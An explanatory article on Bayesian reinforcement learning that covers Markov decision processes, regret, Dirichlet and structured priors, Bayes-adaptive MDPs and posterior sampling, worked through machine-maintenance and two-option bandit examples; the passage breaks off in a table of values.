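# Bayesian reinforcement learning: beliefs over models, Bayes-optimal exploration and posterior sampling

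## The problem of acting while the rules are unknown

Bayesian reinforcement learning is a way of making a series of decisions when the rules of the environment are partly unknown. In reinforcement learning, an agent (a robot's controller, say, or a program that recommends products) acts, observes what happens, receives rewards and tries to collect as much reward as it can over time. In the Bayesian version, the agent also keeps probabilities over whatever it does not know. It starts with a prior, the probabilities it holds before seeing any data. As observations arrive, it uses Bayes' rule to update the prior to a posterior, and it chooses its actions based on that posterior.

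*Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of an online shop that shows a customer one product after another. After each suggestion, the customer adds something to the basket, keeps browsing or checks out. If the shop knew how likely each response was, it could choose its suggestions by planning. It does not know, and it can only find out by showing products to real customers, some of whom will buy less than they would have after a better suggestion.

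### Markov decision processes

The standard mathematical description of such a problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP has S states and A actions. For every state and action, it specifies a reward and the probability of each next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier history.

*A Markovian Decision Process* (Bellman, 1957) illustrates the idea with a factory machine that gradually deteriorates, so that its operator must decide when to inspect it and when to replace parts. In a much smaller version, the machine is either good or worn, and each day the operator either runs it or services it. Running a good machine earns 1 and leaves it good with probability 0.8 and worn with probability 0.2. Running a worn machine earns 0.4 and leaves it worn. Servicing earns nothing, keeps a good machine good, and restores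 a worn one with probability 0.9. After three days the operator starts again with a fresh machine. Each three-day stretch is an episode, and its length is the horizon, H = 3.

A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. The value of a state under a policy is the expected total reward from that state to the end of the episode. To find the best policy, one works backwards from the end. Let $V_n(s)$ be the best achievable value in state $s$ with $n$ steps left, and let $V_0(s) = 0$. Then

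$$V_n(s) = \max_a \Big[\, r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{n-1}(s') \Big],$$

where $r(s,a)$ is the expected immediate reward and $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability of moving to state $s'$. This is the Bellman equation. It rests on what Bellman called the principle of optimality: whatever the first decision was, the remaining decisions must be the best ones for the state that it led to. The agent therefore has to compare only the actions open to it now, each followed by a continuation that it has already worked out.

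With one day left, the operator should run the machine in either condition. With two days left and a worn machine, running earns 0.4 today and 0.4 tomorrow, 0.8 in all. Servicing earns nothing today and an expected 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.94 tomorrow, so the operator should service it. Repeating the calculation gives the following values.

| Days left | Good machine (running is best) | Worn machine, run today | Worn machine, service today |
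|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 1.88 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 2.69 | 1.34 | 1.79 |

Many authors, including Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, also multiply the future term by a discount factor γ, which keeps the total finite when the process has no fixed end. With a fixed horizon, the discount is unnecessary.

The table assumes the operator knows that servicing works with probability 0.9. Suppose instead that this probability is some unknown $p$. With two days left, servicing a worn machine is then worth 0.4 + 0.6$p$, which beats running it only if $p$ exceeds 2/3, so the operator cannot tell which action is better. The operator can learn $p$ only by servicing the machine, and each service loses a day's output.

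### Earning and learning at once

A model is a fully specified MDP, one candidate for what the environment might be. In reinforcement learning the agent does not know which model is true, so each action matters both for its reward and for the information it yields. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues point out that different policies produce different data, so the choice of policy affects what the agent can learn as well as how much reward it collects. Exploitation means using present knowledge to collect reward, and exploration means acting to find out more.

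A greedy agent only exploits: it estimates the model from its data and takes whichever action looks best under that estimate. Strens (2000), in *A Bayesian Framework for Reinforcement Learning*, explains that averages from past observations differ from the true averages, so an agent that acts on them can get stuck with an inferior policy. Suppose an operator services a worn machine once, sees the service fail and estimates $p$ as 0. Under that estimate, running the machine is better however many days are left. The operator therefore never services a worn machine again, and the estimate stays at 0 even if the true value is 0.9.

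The conventional remedy is some randomness. Under the "semi-uniform" policy that Strens describes, the agent mostly acts greedily but picks an action at random with a small probability. Under the Boltzmann policy, actions with higher estimated value are more probable, and a "temperature" setting, which the designer can lower as learning goes on, controls how random the choice is. Strens grants that such rules are often very effective. Somebody has to choose their settings, though, and neither rule directs the random choices towards the actions about which the agent knows least. (Another rule, which Strens had proposed a year earlier, does favour the action that the agent has taken least often.)

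Optimism is a more directed approach. The agent acts as if the most favourable model consistent with the data were true. It tries actions it has hardly tried, since they might be excellent. If one turns out to be poor, the results rule out the favourable model.

### One known option and one new one

The conflict is easiest to see in a problem with a single state. An agent repeatedly chooses between two options, each of which gives a reward of 1 or 0. It knows that the old option gives 1 with probability 0.6. The new option gives 1 with an unknown probability θ, and the agent considers every value of θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. It has a fixed number of choices, T, and its goal is to maximize its total reward. A clinic with a standard treatment and a new drug faces this kind of problem.

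As an MDP, this problem has one state and two actions. Each choice is an episode of a single step, so H = 1 and the number of episodes, K, equals T. Such problems are called bandit problems, after the gambler choosing among slot machines ("one-armed bandits"). Berry and Fristedt (1979), in *Bernoulli One-Armed Bandits*, studied the case with one known and one unknown option, and described the conflict as one between success now and information for later decisions.

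The greedy agent compares averages. Under its prior, the new option pays off with probability 0.5 on average, and the old option pays off with probability 0.6, so the agent takes the old one. The result carries no information about θ. Before the second choice the comparison is therefore still 0.5 against 0.6, and it is the same before the third. However large T is, the greedy agent never tries the new option. Yet there is a 40% chance that θ exceeds 0.6, and in those cases θ averages 0.8. The operator with the failed service was unlucky; this agent has had no bad luck and has made no error in its averages, and it still never learns. (If T = 1 it is right, since there is no later choice for the information to improve.)

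Random exploration does lead the agent to try the new option, but it keeps reducing the agent's reward for as long as the agent keeps choosing, even after the evidence against that option is strong. Suppose the agent picks between the two options at random in 10% of its choices, and so takes the new option by chance in 5% of them. If θ is 0.2, each of those choices yields 0.4 less on average than the other option, so the agent loses an average of 0.02 per choice. An optimistic agent starts with the new option, because nothing yet rules out a θ close to 1, and gives it up once the data rule out a θ above 0.6.

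### Regret and Bayesian regret

Comparing such agents requires a measure of loss. Regret is the expected reward that an agent loses compared with an agent that knew the true model from the start. For bandit problems, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues add up the difference between the reward of the best option and the reward of the chosen option over all T choices, and then usually take the expectation. The same idea carries over to K episodes in an MDP:

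$$\text{Regret}(K, M) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{K} \big( V^{*}_{M}(s_1) - V^{\pi_k}_{M}(s_1) \big)\Big].$$

Here $M$ is the true model, $\pi_k$ is the policy the agent follows in episode $k$, $s_1$ is the starting state, $V^{*}_{M}$ is the best achievable value in $M$, and $V^{\pi_k}_{M}$ is the value of $\pi_k$ in $M$.

Regret depends on which model is true. In the two-option problem, the greedy agent has no regret if θ is 0.6 or less. If θ is 0.9, it loses 0.3 at every choice, so its regret is 0.3T. Regret that grows in proportion to T means the agent keeps losing reward because it doesn't know the true model. If an agent's policies approach the best one, its regret grows more slowly than T.

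Bayesian regret is the average of this quantity over true models drawn from the prior:

$$\text{BayesRegret}(K) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim \text{prior}}\big[\text{Regret}(K, M)\big].$$

An agent that knew θ would take the better option every time. It would earn 0.6 per choice in the 60% of cases where the old option is better and an average of 0.8 in the other 40%, for an overall average of 0.68. The greedy agent earns 0.6, so its Bayesian regret is 0.08T. An agent that always took the new option would earn 0.5 on average, so its regret would be 0.18T.

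A regret guarantee typically holds for every model in some class. It also bounds Bayesian regret if the prior stays within that class, because an average cannot exceed the worst case. A small Bayesian regret does not rule out very bad performance in models to which the prior gives little probability, and it is only as informative as the prior. The benchmark of 0.68T is the same whatever the agent does, so the Bayes-optimal policy, which maximises expected reward under the prior, also minimises Bayesian regret. The policy that minimises worst-case regret may be different.

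### Beliefs about the environment

In model-based Bayesian reinforcement learning, the agent assigns probabilities to possible values of the environment's transition probabilities and rewards, such as $p$ for the machine and θ for the new option. It then uses the Bellman equation to calculate values and policies from these beliefs. Model-free Bayesian methods place probabilities directly on the values of actions or on quantities that describe the policy.

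Vlassis, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, in a chapter also titled *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, note that model-free methods are often simpler to implement, since there is no model to store or update. With these methods, it is less obvious how observed events should change the agent's beliefs about values. Bayesian Q-learning (1998) keeps a separate distribution for the value of each action in each state. The Bellman equation links those values, so observations make the distributions depend on one another, but the method ignores this dependence to keep the representation manageable. Beliefs about transition probabilities avoid much of this problem, because how often servicing works and how often running wears the machine down are separate facts, and an operator can count each one. Prior knowledge is also easier to express about the environment than about values, since an engineer may well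 have an opinion about how often a service succeeds but is unlikely to have one about the figure 1.79 in the table.

Ghavamzadeh and colleagues report that researchers disagree about whether model-based or model-free learning is faster. They cite some evidence that model-based learning gets better results from less data, and some that model-free learning may be more efficient when good policies have a simpler structure than the environment.

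### From clinical trials to sampled models

The Bayesian treatment of the problem is older than the term "reinforcement learning". Thompson (1933), in *On the Likelihood That One Unknown Probability Exceeds Another*, considered two treatments with unknown success rates and objected to collecting many observations before using them to guide action. His rule, now called Thompson sampling, gives each treatment with the probability that it is the better one. According to Jacko (2019), in *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses*, this was the first statement of the two-armed bandit problem. The statistician Herbert Robbins, apparently unaware of Thompson's work, formulated it again in 1952 without a prior. Jacko also quotes the mathematician Peter Whittle's story that the problem had exhausted Allied analysts during the Second World War.

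Bellman's method of working backwards, which he named dynamic programming, made it possible to state the general problem exactly. In *Dynamic Programming and Adaptive Processes*, Bellman and Kalaba (1959) considered processes with fixed but unknown probabilities. They enlarged the state to include both the system's physical state and an "information pattern", the decision-maker's current distribution over the unknowns. Each observation changes that distribution by a known rule, so the enlarged problem is still random, but its rules are all known. In their example, a random disturbance equals 1 with an unknown probability and 0 otherwise. Given the prior, the information pattern is fully described by two integers, the number of ones and the number of zeros so far.

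Ronald Howard's students at MIT studied the problem for MDPs. Silver (1963), in *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities or Rewards*, observed that practically all earlier applications had assumed the transition probabilities and rewards were known exactly, and he put priors on them instead. Martin's *Bayesian Decision Problems and Markov Chains* (1967), which began as an MIT thesis, became the standard account of this work. The field had other names at the time, and Poupart's (2017) encyclopedia entry on Bayesian reinforcement learning still lists "adaptive control processes", "dual control" and "optimal learning" as synonyms.

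These formulations were exact but hard to solve. Duff and Barto, in *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems*, called the general problem intractable. The two best-known responses from the following years came from Strens and Duff. Strens had the agent draw a single model from the posterior at the start of each trial, solve that model by dynamic programming and follow the solution until the trial ended. This procedure is now known as posterior sampling for reinforcement learning, or PSRL. Duff (2002), in *Optimal learning*, kept the full problem, whose enlarged states he called hyperstates. Their number grows exponentially with the planning horizon, so he used simulation to search for good policies without enumerating them.

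## Choosing a prior over models and updating it

Strens's sampled models and Duff's hyperstates both require a prior. Before the agent takes its first action, someone must decide which models are possible and how probable each one is. Bayes' rule then determines every later belief.

### Bayes' rule for models

Let $b(M)$ be the probability that the agent gives to model $M$. The agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives reward $r$ and arrives in state $s'$. Its new belief is

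$$b'(M) = \frac{b(M)\, P_M(s' \mid s,a)\, R_M(r \mid s,a)}{\sum_{M'} b(M')\, P_{M'}(s' \mid s,a)\, R_{M'}(r \mid s,a)},$$

where $P_M$ and $R_M$ are the probabilities of that next state and that reward under $M$. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1. If the possible models form a continuum, an integral replaces the sum. A model gains probability when the observation was more likely under it than under the belief as a whole, and a model that starts at zero stays there.

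The formula does not include how the agent chose $a$, because the probability of that choice is the same whichever model is true and so cancels. The agent can therefore learn just as well from data that an earlier controller collected, unless that controller knew more about the environment than the agent does. In that case, the controller's choices are also evidence. The order of the observations does not matter either, so if the rewards are known, the agent needs to remember only how many times each transition occurred.

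### A short list of candidate models

Suppose the machine's operator knows everything except how often a service works, and thinks the success rate is either 0.35 or 0.7, with equal probability. With two days left, servicing a worn machine is worthwhile only at the higher rate. The operator services the machine three times, and the first two services fail and the third succeeds. That sequence has probability 0.65 × 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.148 if the rate is 0.35, and 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.063 if it is 0.7. The probability of the lower rate is now 0.148 / (0.148 + 0.063), or about 0.70. One more success would reduce it to 0.54.

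The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service has used this kind of belief to set duck-hunting rules since 1995. Its report for the 2025 season describes a set of population models that represent rival hypotheses. Biologists have long disagreed, for instance, about whether hunting deaths add to natural deaths or are offset by fewer deaths from other causes. Each model has a weight. Every year the agency computes the best rules given the current weights and the state of the population, then compares each model's prediction with the next survey. It raises the weights of the models that predicted well and lowers the others. An earlier agency report traces the weights for mid-continent mallards from 1996 to 2019. The agency now uses Bayesian methods to estimate the parameters of a single population model for those mallards.

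Pascal, Akian and colleagues (2021), in *A Universal 2-state n-action Adaptive Management Solver*, point out that conservation managers usually ask experts for the candidate models. This takes a long time, lets in the experts' biases and assumes that the true model is on the list, although a listed model close to the true one can still lead to a good policy. A longer list is more likely to include such a model, but it makes planning harder, and conservation data are too scarce to tell so many candidates apart.

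Pascal and colleagues therefore build the list from policies. With two states and n actions, only n² policies could be optimal, or four when there are two actions. They draw transition probabilities at random, solve each resulting MDP, group the draws by their best policy, and add each group's average to the list. About 30 draws per policy were enough.

### Counting transitions

A list does not suit an operator who has no particular candidates in mind. The usual alternative spreads the prior over every possible set of transition probabilities. Suppose the machine can also break, so that a day's running leaves a good machine good, worn or broken, with unknown probabilities $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$. A Dirichlet prior has one positive parameter for each next state, and its density is

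$$f(p_1, p_2, p_3) \propto p_1^{\alpha_1 - 1}\, p_2^{\alpha_2 - 1}\, p_3^{\alpha_3 - 1}.$$

If the machine ends the day worn, Bayes' rule multiplies this density by $p_2$. The exponent of $p_2$ rises by one, so the posterior is again a Dirichlet distribution, with $\alpha_2 + 1$ in place of $\alpha_2$. A prior that keeps its form under updating is called conjugate. Here, it lets the agent update its beliefs by adding one to a count instead of computing the integral in Bayes' rule.

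With parameters (1, 1, 1), every combination of probabilities has the same density. The operator runs a good machine three times, and it ends up worn twice and broken once, so the parameters become (1, 3, 2). The mean of each probability is its parameter divided by the total: 1/6 for good, 1/2 for worn and 1/3 for broken. A probability with mean $m$ and parameter total $n$ has standard deviation $\sqrt{m(1-m)/(n+1)}$, which is 0.19 for the probability of wear. With ten times the data, twenty worn and ten broken, the parameters are (1, 21, 11) and the standard deviation is 0.08.

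With only two outcomes, the Dirichlet distribution is the Beta distribution, and its two parameters play the same role as Bellman and Kalaba's pair of integers. If an operator starts with (1, 1) for a service's success and failure, then sees two failures and a success, the parameters become (2, 3). The average success rate under this belief is 0.40, compared with 0.45 for the operator with two candidates.

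According to *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2025), most existing work in Bayesian reinforcement learning uses Dirichlet priors. *Adaptive digital twins for predictive decision-making* (2025) also uses them in engineering, updating them by counting observations, for digital twins, which are computer models kept in sync with particular physical objects.

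Rewards can have priors too, though Ghavamzadeh and colleagues note that most model-based work treats the reward function as known, because designers usually set it from knowledge of the task. A Beta prior suits rewards of 0 or 1, and a Dirichlet prior suits rewards from a short list of values. For real-valued rewards, it is common to assume normally distributed noise and put a prior on both its mean and its spread. A uniform prior on the spread can make the posterior collapse to zero spread.

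Ma and Lee (2025), in *EUBRL*, describe a related failure of the normal-gamma prior, the standard conjugate choice for an unknown mean and spread. In a deterministic environment, every reward observed for an action is identical, so the estimated spread can drop to zero. The agent's measured uncertainty about the average reward then drops too, which removes its reason to explore. In their experiments, Ma and Lee still preferred this prior to one with a fixed spread because it adapted better to environments with different amounts of noise.

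### Separate beliefs for every state and action

The standard agent holds one Dirichlet distribution for each state-action pair and treats these distributions as independent. They remain independent after updating, because the probability of a history is a product of transition probabilities and each factor involves just one state-action pair. The belief is a table of S × A × S counts, and each observed transition changes one entry.

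An agent with such a belief learns nothing about one state from what happens in another. That suits the machine, where wear and servicing are separate facts, but not a robot crossing a floor of 100 squares with four possible moves. Suppose the wheels slip 20% of the time on every square. Estimating that rate with a standard deviation of 0.05 takes about 64 observations. With separate beliefs, the robot needs that many for each of the 400 pairs of square and move, or 25,600 in all, even though the rate is the same for every pair.

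How much this hurts depends on the environment. *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a prior under which all intermediate states share one best action with a prior that draws each state's best action independently. There is more to learn in total under the independent prior, but in that construction the first informative visit to a state reveals its best action.

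### Letting one observation inform many states

Vlassis, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues write that learning from scratch is intractable for most real problems because there are too many parameters. Structured priors reduce that number.

The simplest structured priors share parameters between states. Strens's Chain problem, a standard test, has five states in a row. One action moves the agent forward with probability 0.8 and sends it back to the start with probability 0.2, and the other action reverses those probabilities. If the agent keeps a separate belief for each state and action, it has ten sets of five probabilities to learn, or 40 free numbers. If it knows that the only effects are "forward" and "back to the start", and that each action works the same way in every state, it has two numbers to learn.

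Ma and Lee tested sharing a single Dirichlet distribution across all states in LazyChain, a long corridor with a reward at each end and a penalty for every move. Their agent needed fewer steps and succeeded more often than it did without sharing.

Usually a person has to decide which states to group together. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues add that a grouping coarser than the true one may still help, since it makes the estimates less variable, though it introduces some systematic error. The agent can also keep a belief about the grouping, for example by using a Chinese restaurant process as the prior, which does not fix the number of groups in advance.

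Factored models apply when several variables make up the state. Ten yes-or-no variables give 1,024 states, so a full transition table for one action has about a million free probabilities. If each variable's next value depends on only three of the current ones, and the variables change independently given those, 10 × 2³ = 80 probabilities are enough. In Ross and Pineau (2008), the agent learns both the probabilities and which variables influence which. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues report that in some test domains this was more efficient than knowing the influences in advance and learning only the probabilities.

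Counting breaks down when states are continuous, because the agent may never visit exactly the same state twice. A Gaussian process handles this case. It is a prior over functions under which the values at any set of points have a joint normal distribution, and a kernel $k(x,x')$ specifies how strongly the values at two points go together. Suppose the prior mean is zero and the agent observes a value $y$ at point $x_1$, with noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Its belief about the function at another point $x$ then has

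$$\text{mean} = \frac{k(x,x_1)}{k(x_1,x_1)+\sigma^2}\, y, \qquad \text{variance} = k(x,x) - \frac{k(x,x_1)^2}{k(x_1,x_1)+\sigma^2}.$$

Suppose the function gives how much farther a robot slides at each position than its designers predicted, with $k(x,x) = 1$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.25$. The robot slides 1 centimetre too far at one spot. At a nearby spot where the kernel is 0.8, the expected extra slide becomes 0.64 centimetres and the standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.70. At a distant spot where the kernel is 0.1, the expected extra slide is 0.08 centimetres and the standard deviation hardly changes.

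In a hierarchical prior, the parameters of the prior are themselves uncertain, and the agent learns them from data. An operator with twenty machines can model each as having its own rate of wear while learning which rates are typical. Data from the first nineteen machines then provides a sensible prior for the twentieth. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues describe an extension for agents that face many tasks, in which the agent learns how many kinds of environment there are and what each kind is like.

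### When no closed form exists

Structured priors are often not conjugate. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (Guez, Silver and Dayan, 2012) uses an infinite grid in which column $i$ has a hidden quality $p_i$, row $j$ has a hidden quality $q_j$, and the cell where they cross holds a reward with probability $p_i q_j$. The prior is Beta(1, 2) for column qualities and Beta(2, 1) for row qualities, with means of 1/3 and 2/3.

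If the agent finds a reward, Bayes' rule multiplies the density by $p_i q_j$, so the column's quality becomes Beta(2, 2), the row's becomes Beta(3, 1), and the two stay independent. The probability of a reward elsewhere in that column rises from 2/9 to 1/3. If the agent finds nothing, Bayes' rule multiplies the density by $1 - p_i q_j$, which does not split into a column part and a row part. The column's expected quality now depends on the row's quality, dropping to 1/4 if $q_j = 1$ but staying at 1/3 if $q_j = 0$. No simple formula describes the belief after many such observations.

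Guez and colleagues used Markov chain Monte Carlo, which uses a long series of samples in place of a formula. Their program keeps a current estimate of every row and column quality. At each step it picks an observed cell at random and proposes new qualities for that cell's row and column, drawn from Beta distributions that roughly fit the rewards seen there. It then accepts or rejects the proposal with a probability that makes the samples follow the posterior in the long run. In most experiments it accepted more than half of its proposals. The samples are accurate if the program runs for long enough, but it has to run again whenever new data arrive.

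With a particle filter, the agent draws, say, a thousand models (the particles) from the prior and reweights them by Bayes' rule after each observation, as in the two-candidate example. After many observations, a handful of particles carry almost all the weight. The usual remedy is to duplicate the heavy particles and drop the light ones, often adding small random changes so that the copies differ.

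Variational approximation replaces the true posterior with the closest member of a convenient family of distributions. Bayesian Q-learning similarly replaces its exact belief about an action's value with the closest normal-gamma distribution after each observation. The approximation error depends on the family. In the grid example, a family that treats rows and columns as independent would lose the connection between an excellent row and a poor column.

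An ensemble is a list of models produced by training instead of by experts. In *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026), the agent trains N neural networks to predict what happens next, gives each a probability of 1/N, and then updates those probabilities by Bayes' rule. As with any list of models, reweighting cannot help if every network is wrong in the same way.

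### How much weight the prior should have

The parameters of a Dirichlet prior act as imaginary observations. In the broken-machine example, the operator saw wear on two of three days. The table shows the belief about the probability of wear after those three days for different priors.

| Prior | Posterior | Mean for "worn" | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | (1/3, 7/3, 4/3) | 0.58 | 0.22 |
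| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 3, 2) | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| (10, 10, 10) | (10, 12, 11) | 0.36 | 0.08 |

Each posterior mean is a weighted average of the prior mean, 1/3, and the observed frequency, 2/3. The number of observations sets the weight of the data, and the prior's effective sample size sets the weight of the prior, as *Effective sample size estimation based on concordance between p-value and posterior probability* (2025) explains for conjugate priors in general. For a Dirichlet prior, the effective sample size is the sum of its parameters. After three days, the operator with the (10, 10, 10) prior is as certain as the operator who started from (1, 1, 1) and watched for thirty days. The sum can be misleading for priors that link several quantities. *What is your Prior Worth?* (2026) shows that, in one such family, the prior may be equivalent to more or fewer observations than the sum suggests.

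When there is no prior knowledge, a common choice is to set every parameter of the prior to 1 (*Evolving Robustness–Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs*, 2026). For success rates, *Discounted Beta-Bernoulli Reward Estimation for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) finds that a (1, 1) prior does nearly as well as the best prior, and that accuracy suffers only when the sum of the two parameters is large.

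With many possible next states, however, a parameter of 1 for each adds up to a strong prior. Guez and colleagues tested their method on a deterministic problem with nine states. With parameters of 1, an agent that has seen one transition would expect the same result next time with a probability of only 0.2. They instead set each parameter to 1/9, which raises that probability to 0.56. For their grids and maze, they chose a sparse prior, which allows for the possibility that only a few next states can occur.

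### Sources of prior knowledge

Experts can estimate familiar quantities, such as how long a machine lasts, more easily than Dirichlet parameters. *Simulations in Statistical Workflows* (2025) describes a procedure in which a program simulates data from a trial prior, compares the results with the expert's estimates and adjusts the prior until they agree. A newer idea is to have language models collect values from published research. In *Distribird* (2026), language models often chose different types of distribution and levels of confidence for the same quantity, so the choice of language model affects the prior.

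A prior can also come from earlier tasks. *Prior-Aligned Meta-RL* (2025) learns a prior over action values from related tasks and uses it for posterior sampling in a new one. *Scalable Decisions using a Bayesian Decision-Theoretic Approach* (2026) built a prior from a company's past experiments. Assuming that all the experiments shared one true effect made the prior far too strong, but a hierarchical prior gave reasonable results.

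If logged data come from the same environment, the agent can update on them and use the resulting posterior as its starting prior, as *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes. *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (2025) also uses the exception mentioned earlier, since its data come from an expert whose choices carry information about the rewards.

A simulator can supply thousands of transitions, but they are evidence about the simulator rather than the real system. At full weight, 500 simulated days would far outweigh a month of real ones. If each simulated day counts as a fiftieth of a real day, together they are worth ten real days. The one-fiftieth weight is a judgement, so it is sensible to repeat the calculation with other weights and see whether the decision changes. *From priors to performance* (2026) recommends this sensitivity analysis especially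 for priors built from external data.

### Checking a prior before use

A prior can first be checked without data, by drawing models from it, simulating them and judging whether the results look plausible. If an operator puts a uniform prior on the daily probability that a good machine becomes worn, half of all simulated new machines are worn after one day, which anyone who has worked with the machines would reject. In a maze with 100 squares and every Dirichlet parameter set to 1, the most probable destination of any move has a probability of only about 0.05 on average, so no move in the simulated mazes leads reliably anywhere.

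Graphs of such simulations can mislead. Säilynoja, Johnson and colleagues (2025) warn in *Recommendations for visual predictive checks in Bayesian workflow* that many common plots make assumptions that the data may not meet. A smooth curve, for example, can hide that a quantity takes only a few values.

*Approximate posterior recalibration* (2026) describes another check, simulation-based calibration checking, which tests the updating. For the machine, we draw a success rate from the prior, simulate some services at that rate and compute the posterior from the results. We then draw 99 samples from that posterior, count how many lie below the true rate, and repeat the whole procedure many times. If the computation is correct, the count is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99, because the true rate is also a random draw from the posterior given the simulated data. Counts that pile up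 near 0 and 99 show that the computed posteriors are too narrow.

This check can expose errors in a particle filter or a variational approximation, but it cannot show that the prior fits the real machine, because all the data come from the prior. To test that fit, the operator needs real records that were not used to build the prior. The operator goes through them in order, noting the forecast before each event and updating the belief after it. Events with a forecast probability of 30% should happen about 30% of the time. If they happen 60% of the time, the prior or the form of the model is wrong.

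A well-calibrated belief can still be imprecise. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) stresses that the posterior can be very wide even when the model and the computation are correct, and recommends checking separately how much the data have narrowed the belief. In the broken-machine example with a (1, 1, 1) prior, the standard deviation for wear starts at 0.24. It is still 0.19 after three days, so the operator has learned little by then, and it falls to 0.08 after thirty.

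## What the best plan would be

A belief gives the probability of each observation, but a good plan must also account for what the agent will know later. Bellman and Kalaba's enlarged state allows for this, and Duff developed the idea for MDPs as the Bayes-adaptive MDP (BAMDP). A BAMDP is an ordinary MDP with fully known rules, and it describes an agent learning about another MDP whose rules it does not know.

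### Building the problem

Each state of a BAMDP is a hyperstate $(s, b)$, which combines the environment's current state $s$ with the agent's current belief $b$. Suppose the operator knows everything about the machine except the probability $p$ that a service works, and starts with a Beta(1, 1) prior. "Worn, with belief Beta(1, 1)" and "worn, with belief Beta(1, 2)" are different hyperstates, although the machine is in the same condition in both.

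The actions stay the same. The probability of each next state is its average over the models, weighted by the belief:

$$\bar P(s' \mid s, b, a) = \sum_{M} b(M)\, P_M(s' \mid s, a).$$

With a Dirichlet belief, the agent can compute this average directly from the counts. Bayes' rule determines the next belief once the agent has seen $s'$, so that belief needs no separate probability. If the operator services the worn machine, the next hyperstate is equally likely to be "good, Beta(2, 1)" or "worn, Beta(1, 2)". If the operator runs it, the hyperstate stays at "worn, Beta(1, 1)", since running the machine gives no information about servicing.

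Arumugam and Singh (2022), in *Planning to the Information Horizon of BAMDPs via Epistemic State Abstraction*, carry rewards over unchanged, so running a worn machine earns 0.4 whatever the operator believes. Unknown rewards need only a small adjustment, because adding states can turn them into unknown transitions, as Kolter and Ng (2009) point out in *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time*. For the new option in the two-option problem, "paid" and "not paid" become states with known rewards, and θ is the probability of reaching "paid". The agent's expected reward from that option is then the mean of its belief about θ.

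The horizon of the BAMDP is all T = KH steps, not just the H steps of one episode, because the reset at the end of an episode restores the machine but does not change the operator's belief. Suppose the machine wears out on the first day of an episode. Under Beta(1, 1), servicing it is worth 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7 over the remaining two days, and running it is worth 0.8. On the last day the operator should run the machine whatever $p$ is, so the result of a service cannot help until a later episode. The operator should therefore run the worn machine in the final episode, but service it when enough episodes remain, giving up 0.1 to start finding out whether $p$ exceeds 2/3.

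The Bellman equation now has the same form as before:

$$V_n(s,b) = \max_a \Big[\, r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} \bar P(s' \mid s,b,a)\, V_{n-1}(s', b') \Big],$$

where $n$ counts all the remaining steps, $V_0 = 0$, and $b'$ is the belief after the agent has seen action $a$ lead from $s$ to $s'$. A policy that takes a maximising action in every hyperstate is Bayes-optimal.

### A known problem in place of an unknown one

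The operator does not know $p$ but does know the probability of every next hyperstate, which is all the Bellman equation requires. Guez and colleagues describe this construction as moving the uncertainty from the rules of the environment into an enlarged state.

Averaging over models afresh at every step works even though only one model is true throughout, as the new option shows. Its first try gives a reward with probability 1/2. After a reward the belief is Beta(2, 1), so the second try gives a reward with probability 2/3, and the probability of two rewards in a row is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. Averaging over the possible true rates directly also gives 1/3, which is the mean of θ² when θ is uniform between 0 and 1. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Deep, Sparse Sampling* (Grover, Basu and Dimitrakakis, 2020) gives the general result that working backwards over hyperstates yields the highest average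 value any policy can reach, where the average is over models weighted by the belief. The best policy depends on the whole history of observations in the original MDP but only on the current hyperstate in the BAMDP, because the hyperstate contains everything relevant from that history.

### Exploration without a bonus

The equation above differs from ordinary planning only in using averaged probabilities and in computing the future value from the updated belief $b'$. It doesn't add a term to the reward to make unfamiliar actions attractive, as many exploration methods do.

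The mean model uses the same averaged probabilities but, as Ma and Lee explain, it fixes the belief during planning, so $V_{n-1}(s', b)$ replaces $V_{n-1}(s', b')$. In the two-option problem, an agent that plans with the mean model expects 0.5 from the new option however often it imagines trying it. This is the greedy agent, which never tries the new option. The Bayes-optimal agent takes into account that it would choose the new option again after a reward and stop after a failure.

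Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, give an example with larger stakes. A caterpillar hatches on a weed that provides 21 units of food per step. Moving to or from a neighbouring bush costs 5. The bush provides 150 units per step with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise. With a discount factor of 0.95, staying on the weed forever is worth 21/0.05 = 420. A planner that holds its belief fixed values the bush at 15 per step, so moving there for good is worth 280, and it stays on the weed. The Bayes-optimal plan is to go, take one bite, and return if there is no food. Its value is

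$$-5 + 0.95\Big[\,0.1 \times 3000 + 0.9 \times (-4.75 + 0.9025 \times 420)\Big] \approx 600.$$

Both planners have the same prior and the same rewards. The second one goes because it can count on coming back.

### Solving the two-option problem

The old option, labelled "known" below, pays with probability 0.6, and the belief about the new one starts at Beta(1, 1). Because there is only one state, a hyperstate is just a belief. Working backwards from the last of three choices gives the following values. Each entry assumes that the agent takes the option in the column heading now and chooses as well as possible afterwards.

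| Choices left | Belief | New option | Known option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Beta(3, 1) | 0.750 | 0.600 |
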